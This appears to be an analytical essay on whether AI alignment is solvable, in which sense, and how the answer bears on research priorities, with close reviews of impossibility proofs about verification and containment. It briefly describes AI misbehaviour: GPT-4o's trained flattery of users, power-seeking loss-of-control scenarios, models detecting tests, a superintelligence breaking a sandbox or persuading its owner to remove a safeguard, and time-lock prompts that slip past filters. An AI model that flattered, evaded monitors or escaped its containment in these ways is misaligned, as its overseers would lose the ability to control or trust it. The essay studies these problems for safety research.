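# Whether AI alignment is solvable, and how the answer should change the priority of alignment research

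## The question, and which claim of solvability is meant

AI alignment is the task of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when they cannot check its work. A failure from 2025 shows the problem on a small scale. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, to give helpful answers, but an update shaped by positive user feedback trained it to give answers that people liked. The updated model flattered users excessively. Many users rated it highly, but the flattery had some serious consequences and OpenAI rolled the update back, as *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* recounts.

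Anybody could recognize that flattery by reading it. Superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, is a harder case because people might be unable to judge its output. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, describes present work as alignment "on easy mode" because researchers can still understand what the models produce. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the outcome he most wants to avoid "loss of control", in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead.

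According to Transformer's 2026 news report *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough. Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering the field, suspects that alignment is not solvable. In *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?*, Ellen (2025) writes that if so, the alignment community is not viable. Confidence that the problem is easy and confidence that it is impossible therefore both seem to lead researchers to stop working on it. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* instead treats solvability as a reason to join the field, because few people work on the problem and it is solvable "if we get our act together".

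People who call AI alignment "solvable" disagree about whether that makes alignment research a higher or lower priority. One reason is that research is useful only where extra work changes the outcome, and a problem can be solvable whether or not it does. The other is that people use "solvable" for at least seven different claims.

### Difficulty, default and the value of extra work

The difficulty of a problem is the total research effort needed to solve it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, models it as a threshold, so that the problem is completely solved once total effort reaches that level and not solved at all before then. Nobody knows the threshold in advance, and for nuclear fusion or an unproved mathematical conjecture, people may not know it to within a factor of ten. The threshold is a simplification, though it suits some research well. *Beware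 point estimates of problem difficulty* gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, where 99 of the 100 steps of a proof are worth far less than the whole proof if nobody ever finds the last step.

A problem is solved by default if work that will happen anyway solves it, without the extra effort under consideration. The claim that alignment will be solved by default is therefore a forecast about other people's work, and it still assumes that work is necessary. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso still wants "all the obvious things for alignment" done, but he expects existing tools to suffice and would move spare effort to other causes, including animal suffering and the welfare of digital minds. On his page at MATS, a research training programme, he calls alignment basically solved for current models but counts future models as a remaining risk.

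Marginal value is the expected benefit of one more unit of effort, given all the effort others will supply. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has a 60% chance of solving alignment without a certain team and a 60.2% chance with it. The team's marginal value is 0.2 percentage points multiplied by the value of a solution. Someone certain that alignment is easy, or certain that it is impossible, would give the same chance with or without the team, so the team's marginal value would be zero. Few people are that certain. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. As Transformer points out, that is still a very high chance of human extinction.

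Funders often split marginal value into three factors. Holden Karnofsky developed the scheme around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grant-making project, and Cotton-Barratt gave it a formal version in late 2014, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Scale (also called importance) is the good done per percent of the problem solved. Tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources that one extra dollar buys. Multiplied together, the intermediate units cancel:

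good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

To illustrate the last factor, an extra $1 million is a 1% increase for a field that spends $100 million a year, but a 0.01% increase for one that spends $10 billion (these figures are also invented).

"Solvability" can mean that a solution exists, which is a yes-or-no matter. The EA Forum's *Tractability* page instead gives it as another name for tractability, which is a matter of degree and depends on what more money would do. *ITN 201* warns of problems that may be solvable in theory although doubling the investment would solve almost none of them. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, ties tractability to the chance of eventual success, so a project that is probably impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine, has almost no tractability. A proof that alignment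 is impossible would therefore show that it is intractable, but we would still know almost nothing about its tractability if a solution were proved to exist.

### Seven claims behind one word

Somebody who calls alignment solvable may mean any of these:

- Developers could align every possible system, whatever its design.
- At least one buildable system of the required capability would be aligned, whether or not anyone finds it. This is the sense that "solvable in principle" has here.
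- A single procedure could take any finished system and report correctly whether it is aligned.
- Some buildable system would be aligned well enough for its job, though not perfectly.
- Some buildable system would be aligned and would stay that way indefinitely, through its own later changes and those of the world around it.
- People will find a method before anyone builds systems that need it.
- Developers will use the method once they have it.

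"Solvable in time" covers the last two together, since a method that sits in a drawer protects nobody.

If developers could align every possible AI system, they could build an aligned one, provided they can build a system of that capability at all. But building an aligned system does not require being able to align every system, because developers can choose a design with alignment in mind and need only one that works. An argument that some AI systems are impossible to align therefore does not show that alignment is unsolvable in principle.

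Permanent alignment likewise implies alignment now, and perfect alignment implies good-enough alignment, but the reverse doesn't hold in either case. The standard for "good enough" also changes. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), from the blog Windows on Theory, describes models that become more aligned on multiple measures as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes that come with the capability. The claim that alignment is good enough could therefore be true of one generation of systems and false of the next, even if no model got worse.

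The claim that people can check whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned is separate from the other claims of solvability. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input. The standard example is whether a program will ever stop running. Yet a programmer who writes a loop that counts to ten knows that it stops. Similarly, people might build one aligned system, with good grounds for trusting it, even if nobody could check an arbitrary system. It is also possible that a flawless checker could exist and every powerful system would fail the check. Proofs of undecidability bear first on the claim about checking, and applying them to the other claims takes further argument.

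People can find a working alignment method only if one exists, so the chance of finding one in time can't exceed the chance that one exists, and it can be much lower. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known pessimist about alignment, does not claim that it is impossible in principle. He has written that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but he expects that they will have to work without it and get it right on the first critical try. Leike, who is far more hopeful, makes a related distinction in *Alignment is not solved*: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn’t mean it’s solved."

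Whether people will put a solution into practice is a further question. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe and aligned AI is possible but does not expect companies to deliver it without regulation, according to Transformer. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Both see whether people will try as a large part of the problem.

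### What "in principle" is supposed to mean

In January 2025, Ellen asked anyone who had claimed that alignment is solvable in principle what they meant by each term. He complained that researchers tend to make the claim confidently in one sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy. The analogies he had heard were that humans are generally intelligent and can align with other humans, that language models already do much of what people want, and that other engineering problems looked impossible and then got solved.

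These analogies support different claims, all of them weakly. Cooperation among humans is evidence about minds of roughly equal power. The good behaviour of language models is evidence about systems that people can still supervise. The record of engineering is evidence about whether determined people tend to find solutions that exist, but it is skewed towards successes because impossible projects were never completed.

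He got few answers. One respondent took "possible in principle" to mean that an aligned system exists among possible mathematical things, whether or not humans can find it. When questioned, the respondent narrowed this to a system that could run on a computer in the physical world. Another took it to mean that alignment gets solved in some possible world, counting any world without logical contradictions as possible. Under that definition, alignment could be solvable in principle even if the only way to achieve it was lost when Abraham Lincoln was assassinated in 1865.

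The narrower reading, that an aligned system could run on real hardware, is the useful one, because a research programme might at least reach a system of that kind. A funder learns almost nothing from the claim that alignment is logically possible, since that would be true even if an aligned system could exist only under different laws of physics.

Ellen also offered his own definition of alignment. "At the minimum", it means controlling the system's components, as they change over time, so that the probability that they do not cause human extinction is above some high floor that people can guarantee. Control means feedback loops that detect the system's effects, model them, compare them with a reference and correct them. He chose this as a minimum that most uses of the word "alignment" could share. The definition rules out only extinction, but it demands strong assurance. The phrase "as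 they change over time" requires indefinite alignment, and the guaranteed floor requires a form of checking. Somebody could therefore reject solvability on Ellen's definition and still consistently believe that it is possible to build a system that would in fact never harm anyone.

The same difference comes up in the discussion under *The control problem*, his longer case that lasting control may be impossible, where two participants argue about different claims among the seven. One asks whether any explicit reasoning process could keep the physical side effects of such a system aimed away from bad outcomes through repeated rounds of feedback. The other replies that a one-shot attempt to align a system does not involve such a loop, at least at the start.

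### Carlsmith's narrower target

On Carlsmith's account, people solve the alignment problem if they avoid a loss of control (Safety), gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI (Benefits), build superintelligent agents (Creation), and become able to safely elicit those agents' main beneficial capabilities (Elicitation). This standard is demanding about capability, but it does not require the agents to share human values. A system that behaves well partly because its options are limited can count, so his "solving" is a little broader than alignment in the sense of what a system pursues.

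He then lists what he does not require:

- safety at all scales, meaning the ability to go on safely to the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build
- safety that stays competitive with extremely incautious rivals
- permanent safety
- safety even for the first few decades after superintelligence arrives
- complete alignment, meaning AI systems that fully share the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection

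Carlsmith leaves them out because the first safe superintelligence could help with the rest. He remarks that if such systems try their hardest and report that they cannot find a safe way to go further, humans working alone would not have done better.

Solving alignment under Carlsmith's definition does not guarantee safety. One developer could meet all four conditions while a rogue AI is already loose elsewhere, or while holding too small a share of overall power to matter. The choice of definition affects priorities because a weaker standard makes a solution more likely but less valuable. Combining the probability of meeting Carlsmith's definition with the value of permanent safety will overstate the case for research, and the reverse combination will understate it.

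People could also fail to solve the problem without losing control. In Carlsmith's terms, they "avoid" the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and they "handle" it if they build them but can use them safely only for limited tasks, such as mathematical research, or under very tight restrictions. They may still get many of the benefits of such agents in other ways, such as from narrower AI systems, or they may give those benefits up. So even somebody who thinks alignment is unsolvable has options worth pursuing.

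### Whether "solving" is the wrong word

*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* objects to treating alignment as a problem that can be solved. It argues that talk of a solution assumes that the aims of an AI system and of the people it serves can be reduced to a finite list and do not change. People disagree about whom the system should obey. Individual users may want harmful things, shareholders want profit, majorities oppress minorities, and the developers are a small and unrepresentative group. An objective morality might settle the matter, but nobody has found one, and an AI system's claim to have found it would be hard to verify. These aims also change over time, so the paper compares alignment to parenting, marriage, geopolitics and the economy, which people maintain rather than solve.

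One reader replied that a system generally competent at managing, maintaining and negotiating would be a solution. Another was not especially pessimistic about solvability in principle but thought there was a 70% chance that AI companies are wrong to treat alignment as purely a machine-learning problem.

The reply about competence seems right as far as it goes. Cities never finish cleaning their water, but engineers have solved the problem of clean water in the sense that they know how to do it and keep doing it. If "solved" is understood this way, the objection counts against claims of perfect and permanent alignment but not against more modest ones. The question of whom to obey is harder to set aside. *Types and degrees of alignment* observes that no system can simultaneously do what a person says, what the person means, what is best for the person and what society wants. We have to specify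 what a system should be aligned with before we can ask whether alignment is achievable, and choosing what developers or users intend leaves conflicts among those people unsettled.

The objection changes how the benefit of alignment research grows with effort more than it changes the size of that benefit. If alignment is maintenance, a little more work may add a little more safety each year, and a single threshold that research either crosses or misses is a poor model. But the essay also points to a difference between AI and its own analogies. Its author struggles to keep ten-year-olds aligned despite being smarter and more powerful than they are, whereas advanced AI would be smarter and more powerful than people. Maintenance works when people can repair what goes wrong. If a single lapse could be irreversible, the threshold model applies again. The essay calls for the best alignment techniques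 possible and a different idea of success, and it does not recommend less research.

### Matching the claim to the decision

Each of the seven claims matters to somebody, though rarely to the same person.

| Claim | Decision that turns on it |
|---|---|
| Developers could align every possible system | Whether the world can let anyone build any design and repair it afterwards |
| Some buildable system would be aligned | Whether alignment research can succeed at all, or only a permanent ban and other protection can |
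| One procedure could check any finished system | Whether a regulator can rely on inspecting finished systems, without rules on how developers build them |
| Some buildable system would be aligned well enough | How much capability and authority to release at a given stage |
| Some buildable system would stay aligned indefinitely | Whether to hand over power that nobody can take back, and how much to budget for upkeep |
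| People will find a method in time | How to divide effort between research and delay (any pause, slowdown or ban that postpones more capable systems) |
| Developers will use the method | Whether to spend on law, inspection and the sharing of methods |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder sees a 95% chance that some buildable system would be aligned, a 50% chance that people will solve alignment in time, and a 5% chance that one procedure could check any system. These beliefs are consistent. The first two would conflict only if the 50% were higher than the 95%, because people can't solve alignment in time unless a solution exists. The 5% doesn't conflict with either, because solving alignment doesn't require a procedure that can check every system. Her beliefs leave a 5% chance that no solution exists, a 45% chance that one exists but people fail to find it or use it soon enough,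 and a 50% chance that they succeed.

If she saw a proof that nobody can check every possible system, her 5% would fall to zero, but she would have little reason to change the other two figures. A proof that an aligned system can be built would raise her 95% to 100%. If her chance of success given that a solution exists stayed at 50/95, or about 53%, her figure for "in time" would rise only from 50% to about 53%, even though whether a solution exists is the question people argue about most often. Suppose her 50% came from a 62.5% chance that somebody finds a method in time and an 80% chance that developers then use it. A law that made its use certain would raise her 50% to 62.5%.

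She still has no reason to fund research or to leave it alone. Which she should do depends on how much of the 45% could be recovered by more work, given what everyone else will do. One more good team may be enough to recover some of it, but other parts may take another century.

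## Checking the proofs that alignment cannot be guaranteed

Several papers claim to prove that nobody can guarantee the alignment of an advanced AI system. Most prove only that no general procedure can tell aligned systems from misaligned ones. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected more than 40 impossibility results from mathematics, physics, economics and AI, and concluded that the ones based on logical deduction rule out 100% guarantees. They also found that some of the theorems are too specific, or depend too much on implicit assumptions, to apply widely.

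### Why no program can check every program

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop, is undecidable. This means that no algorithm gives the right answer for all programs. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

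Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply this to AI. They assume that somebody has already turned human values into a "judge", a program that takes any input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Building the judge may be the hardest part of the problem. They then ask whether a given AI system satisfies the judge on every input.

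Suppose a perfect checker could answer that question for any system. To find out whether some program M ever stops, we write a new program that responds to every question in two steps. It first runs M and throws away the result, then passes the question to an AI system that we know satisfies the judge. If M stops, the new program gives the same answers as the aligned system. If M runs for ever, the new program never answers, which we count as misaligned. The checker would therefore approve the new program if and only if M stops, so we could use it to solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do that, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

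If a silent program counts as aligned because it does no harm, the proof still works with a misaligned system in the second step. The checker then approves the new program only if M runs for ever.

Melo and colleagues also describe a more vivid version. If a perfect checker existed, somebody could build an AI system that runs a built-in copy of the checker on the system's own code and misbehaves on one input whenever the verdict is "aligned", which would make that verdict wrong.

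This result refutes only one of the seven claims that people make with the word "solvable", the claim that one procedure could check any finished system. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend that developers start from components with proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties. This method yields an unlimited number of systems that are provably aligned relative to the judge.

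### From halting to harm

The best-known paper of this kind, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), argues that no function can take any program and its input and decide whether running the program will harm humans. The input may be as complex as the state of the world. The proof uses a program that first runs an arbitrary computation and then a routine that harms people. It assumes that the first part is harmless because it runs in isolation, and that the harmful routine exists and takes a finite time. The combined program then does harm if and only if the first computation stops, so a general harm detector would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

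So far the proof concerns arbitrary programs. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which itself considers powerful AI systems impossible to contain, describes the proof as working "but only for arbitrary programs". To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program. This assumption matters a lot, because if one fixed machine will run any program it is given, including programs that end in harm, then predicting what it does on all inputs is as hard as predicting all programs.

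Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers reason about particular programs every day, and some have formally verified an operating system. The extra assumption need not hold, because the problems we want an AI to solve are not arbitrary, so developers could build one that does not run arbitrary subroutines. CSER doesn't claim that such a system would be easy to predict in practice, and expects unintended consequences to be a serious source of risk.

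Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about languages is weak, because a program that counts to ten is just as predictable in a Turing-complete language as in any other. Their stronger point is about inputs, since a train scheduler has a limited set of them, but nobody can list the situations that a system meant to end epidemics and poverty will face.

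Researchers also disagree about whether Rice's theorem covers the properties we care about. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that the theorem cannot in general settle whether it is possible to decide if a machine has a trait such as being contained or being moral. This may be because the theorem covers properties of a program's inputs and outputs, but the same outputs can be harmless in a chess computer and deadly in a power station. Fox's result removes one general argument for impossibility, but it doesn't provide a way to check for these traits, and Rice's theorem still holds for properties of inputs and outputs.

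### A heater that can run any program

CSER's suggestion was to avoid arbitrary subroutines. In fact a program can run them and still be provably safe in some respect. Here is an invented heater controller:

1. Take any program that anyone supplies and run it for at most a million steps, sealed off from the heater.
2. If it finishes with a number between 0 and 2, set the heater to that many kilowatts.
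3. Otherwise, set the heater to 0.

The controller never sets the heater above 2 kilowatts, because only steps 2 and 3 set the heater and neither can set it higher than that. This holds whatever the supplied program does, whoever wrote it, and even if it is much cleverer than we are. Yet by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every possible controller whether it will ever choose a setting above 2 kilowatts. The proof is compatible with the theorem because it relies on the layout of this particular controller, which we chose to make the proof easy.

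Melo and colleagues propose the same design for AI systems in general. The design takes any system that always stops, runs the judge on each output, and replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default that the judge accepts. The judge therefore accepts everything the combined system returns. The combined system runs more slowly than the original, and it might return the default so often that it becomes useless.

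The heater's judge is the rule "between 0 and 2". Nobody has written a comparable rule for a system that gives medical advice or runs a company, and Melo and colleagues call this the main practical difficulty. The proof also assumes that the machine runs the code as written and that the seal holds. A superintelligence might find a hardware fault that breaks the seal, or persuade the owner to delete step 3. In either case the proof would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to the actual machine.

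### Finite machines and hard cases

Turing's and Rice's theorems concern machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Melo and colleagues observe that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and therefore always stops. If its input has a fixed length of L bits, alignment with the judge is decidable, because a checker could try all 2^L possible inputs.

This doesn't help much by itself. An input of 300 bits, about 37 characters of plain text, has around 2 × 10^90 possible values, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Limits on the input matter as much as the guarantee of stopping. For example, a program that takes a number n and reports whether some other machine stops within n steps always finishes, but no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether any n will make it report "yes". Melo and colleagues add that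 the guarantee of stopping disappears when developers put a language model in an open-ended loop, as they do to make an agent, unless they build in something like a step counter.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the most useful account of the finite case because it covers the kind of system that companies deploy. It repeats the argument from Rice's theorem for Turing-complete systems, but grants that deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete, because they have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision. For these models, the relevant result is that checking a property of a standard feed-forward network is NP-hard. A fast method that worked on every such network would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems, including many in scheduling and logic, for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists think no such method exists,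 but this assumption (P ≠ NP) is unproved.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result. It means that any fast checker will fail on some networks, but it doesn't establish whether a network trained to be easy to check would be one of them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which is otherwise pessimistic, accepts that results of this sort do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Agarwal writes that exact solvers are practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers, though their worst-case running time grows exponentially. A frontier language model is many orders of magnitude larger than those components.

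*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), the first version of the harm paper, compares containment to the search for "busy beavers", which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general. At the time, people believed that about 40 programs with only five states never stop, but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state cases. So people can answer particular questions even where no general method exists, but doing so can take decades even for tiny programs. The proof that no five-state program beats the record holder came 35 years after the record holder was discovered.

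### What finite testing can establish

Agarwal's second theorem is about evidence, and the paper illustrates it with a family of simple programs. Each takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above the program's threshold, and 0 otherwise. A program counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and a threshold of 0.06 is misaligned. These two programs differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who never tries a number in that gap cannot tell them apart. Any finite set of tests leaves gaps, so there is always an aligned program and a misaligned one that give the same outputs on every test.

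From the two theorems Agarwal derives a trilemma. A checker is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it runs reasonably fast. No checker can be all three, but any two are possible:

| Properties kept | Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Exact solvers | Speed, which can become exponentially worse with size |
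| Sound and tractable | Calculating guaranteed bounds on the output over a limited range of inputs | Any verdict on inputs outside that range |
| Complete and tractable | Scoring systems on tests or with a reward model | Protection against a misaligned system that scores well |

Agarwal puts nearly all current alignment evaluation in the last row.

The second theorem is weaker than Agarwal claims. The paper states it for every fast checker, but the proof covers only checkers that learn about a system by running it. Someone who can read the code of the two threshold programs can tell them apart without any tests, because one contains 0.04 and the other 0.06. The trilemma still holds, because it follows from the first theorem. But the practical conclusion that finite tests are not enough applies to testing from the outside, and doesn't rule out learning more by studying a system's internals.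 Reading the weights of a large neural network is much harder than reading a single threshold, though, and the first theorem still limits what a general method could do with them.

In an experiment, Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a small square of inputs, then applied a sound and fast checking method to larger and larger parts of the square. The method certified regions of up to 49% of the square and returned no verdict at 64% or above. Agarwal treats this as confirmation of the trilemma. It is a decent illustration of the trade-off, but the network was right at only 95% of the points on a grid, so it may have broken the rule somewhere in the square. If it did, the method was correct not to certify the whole square. An exact solver could probably have determined whether such a small network broke the rule.

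Perhaps a high probability of safety is enough. Alfonseca and colleagues say that approximate methods leave, at best, "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". We accept such error rates for bridges and medicines. In the 2016 version of their paper, they said that billions of programs run on connected machines with no formal guarantee that none will start a nuclear war, and that people are still rightly confident, for practical purposes, that none will. They were not sure the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

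The lower the failure rate we want to establish, the more tests we need. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the situations it meets, and we test it on n situations drawn at random from the same population. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that is about 5%, so after 3,000 clean tests we can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in a billion, we would need about 3 billion clean tests. If the system takes a million actions a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 failures a day. That may be tolerable for a chatbot, but not for a system that could cause a catastrophe with one action.

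The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble deployment and that we can recognise a failure. The first assumption is doubtful if the system can tell when people are testing it, and the second if people can't evaluate its work. Agarwal similarly argues, in formal terms, that people have no direct measure of alignment and can calibrate the error rate only against proxies. These problems are serious, but they concern evidence, and no theorem about undecidability establishes how large the remaining error must be.

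### Filters that are weaker than the model

If nobody can certify a model, developers might instead use a filter to block harmful requests before they reach it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a limit on this approach. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that seals a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. An attacker could use one to hide a harmful request from a filter that has too little computation to open it, while the model has enough.

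The theorem applies to any source of innocent prompts with enough variety. For each such source, there is a source of adversarial prompts that takes about as much compute to run, and a language model that produces harmful outputs when given those prompts, such that no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish the two sources.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers have not proved, and that the filter is much faster than the model. A company can avoid the result by using as much computation for the filter as for the model, though this roughly doubles the total. The theorem also guarantees only that some model is vulnerable in this way, not that every model is. It is evidence against the claim that developers could build any system they like and align it afterwards by adding a filter that uses much less computation. It gives no reason to think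 that a model can't itself be aligned, and the paper's title suggests instead that alignment has to rely on the model's own judgement.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the broadest claim of impossibility in a June preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, and tries to rule out the ways around impossibility described above, starting with finite machines.

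Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For every Turing machine, there is a logical sentence that is true of some finite arrangement of objects exactly when the machine stops, because the arrangement can record the machine's entire run. An algorithm that could decide which sentences hold in all finite arrangements would therefore solve the halting problem. He interprets the arrangements as hardware configurations. Exhaustive search can check whether a safety rule holds for one fixed configuration, though it may take impossibly long. But no algorithm can decide for every safety rule whether it holds across all finite configurations.

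He presents this as an answer to Melo and colleagues, who rely on finite machines that stop. It answers them only if a guarantee must cover every possible configuration, but a developer needs one only for the configurations the system will actually have. Gumbau Mezquita replies that self-modification could lead to any configuration. His argument therefore depends on the system having unlimited freedom to rewrite itself.

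He also cites Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Any consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic, and whose axioms an algorithm can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Gumbau Mezquita infers that, whatever framework of proof we adopt, some safe systems will have no proof of safety in it. A checker that relies on proofs will therefore reject some safe designs. A developer can then choose a different design, since Gödel's theorem doesn't show that every design, or every useful one, lacks a proof of safety.

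The preprint's main theorem concerns a rule that rewrites any program into a successor whose behaviour depends only on the present program's behaviour. The theorem assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never answers counts as unsafe and stays unsafe when rewritten. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether rewriting it will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status.

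Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that no algorithm can predict whether a program already known to be safe will remain safe after the next rewrite. This doesn't follow. A rule that replaces every program with one that never answers meets all his conditions, but prediction is trivial because the successor of a safe program is always unsafe. His conclusion does hold for some other rules, so no single procedure can handle every form of self-modification. But this doesn't establish his larger claim that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The heater controller's supplied program could rewrite itself every hour for ever, and the 2-kilowatt limit would still hold as long as nothing could alter steps 2 and 3. He accepts a version of this point, saying that the theorem may not apply if developers permit only a small, fixed set of changes, though the system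 would lose some capacity for self-improvement.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers using one advanced AI to supervise another. He argues that a supervisor able to fully audit a general system must be just as general, so it needs checking too, and the top of any finite chain remains unchecked. This is a fair objection if the supervisor has to work out for itself whether an arbitrary system is safe. But if the supervised system has to supply a proof, a short, well-understood program can check it, because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option, called "proof-carrying code", and objects that the system could not take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. We would lose some useful actions but could have confidence in the rest.

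### Building a system that comes with a proof

The most developed attempt to make this trade is Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of approaches that David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't. Others can then audit the result.

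The theorems rule out a verifier that gives the right verdict on every system, but not one that approves a system only when it has a proof and otherwise withholds approval. Developers would then have to build a system that passes. In Agarwal's terms, this approach gives up completeness. How much that sacrifices in practice is unknown, since nobody has built a system of frontier capability to pass such a verifier, and it's possible that no sufficiently capable system would pass.

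The heater example shows how the three parts fit together, and also the main weakness. We have proved something about the heater's setting, but people care about the room's temperature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world model contains two facts: heating warms the room above the outdoor air by at most 10 °C per kilowatt, and the outdoor air never exceeds 10 °C. The specification is that the room must stay at or below 30 °C. The proof is that 2 kilowatts can add at most 20 °C to outdoor air of at most 10 °C, so the room cannot exceed 30 °C.

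Now suppose a spring day reaches 18 °C. The room may reach 38 °C, even though the proof contains no mistake and the controller worked as designed. Better insulation or a second heater would have the same effect. The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model, and nothing in a wrong model shows that it is wrong.

For a heater, we can measure the relevant facts and leave a margin for error. An AI that designs drugs would need a model of human biology that covers side effects nobody has seen, and one that negotiates or gives advice would need a model of how people respond to it. Agarwal finds the same difficulty in more limited forms of verification, where ensuring that the certified range of inputs covers what the system will meet is harder than the verification itself. The problem is worse for a superintelligence, which may be able to act through channels that nobody thought to include.

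But Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't need a complete model of the world for every use. A developer could restrict a powerful system to outputs such as mathematical proofs, software with exact requirements, or power grid settings, which people can check against a narrow, well-understood model. Such a system would provide some of the benefits of superintelligence. It is still unclear how much of the economy, and of the work needed to protect the world from less careful developers, falls within domains that people can model this well.

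### What the proofs should do to each claim

Melo, Alfonseca, the Turing-complete half of Agarwal's first theorem and most of Gumbau Mezquita's preprint all rest on the halting problem or on Rice's 1953 extension of it, so they should not count as separate pieces of evidence. A reader who already knew Rice's theorem and saw that it applies to AI should barely change their view when another such paper appears. The results on the hardness of checking finite networks and the limits on fast filters do add some evidence, because they rest on different assumptions and apply to machines that people can build.

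| Claim | What the proofs should do to a reader's credence |
|---|---|
| Developers could align every possible system | Lower it for any plan that adds a cheap filter to an arbitrary model. Other methods of aligning a system are barely affected. |
| Some buildable system would be aligned | Leave it where it was. |
| One procedure could check any finished system | Cut it to zero for programs in general, and close to zero for a procedure that is always right and fast on every large network. |
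| Some buildable system would be aligned well enough | Leave it where it was, because none of the proofs sets a minimum failure rate. |
| Some buildable system would stay aligned indefinitely | Lower it if the system may rewrite itself without limits and people require proof in advance. Otherwise change it little. |
| People will find a method in time | Lower it slightly, because the proofs remove a convenient shortcut and leave more work to do. |
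| Developers will use the method | Lower it slightly if the method is a provable design, which may be slower or less capable than its rivals. |

The small reductions in the last two rows are judgements about cost and incentives, and no theorem implies them. Someone who had expected regulators to inspect finished models with a universal test should reduce "in time" by more, because that plan has failed. Someone who lowered their probability that an aligned system could be built from 90% to 20% purely because of Rice's theorem should go back to 90%.

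## Checking the arguments that alignment has no fixed or lasting target

Some arguments against alignment would survive even if people could check any AI system perfectly. Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence gives the fullest recent statement of them in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He makes three claims:

- Alignment is not well defined, because people have no single, stable set of values to align a system with.
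- Even if somebody specifies a target, nobody can guarantee that a system will meet it in open-ended use.
- A system that did meet its target could still do harm once it interacts with other systems, people and institutions.

He accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. His second claim rests partly on the limits of verification and partly on the cumulative effect of rare failures.

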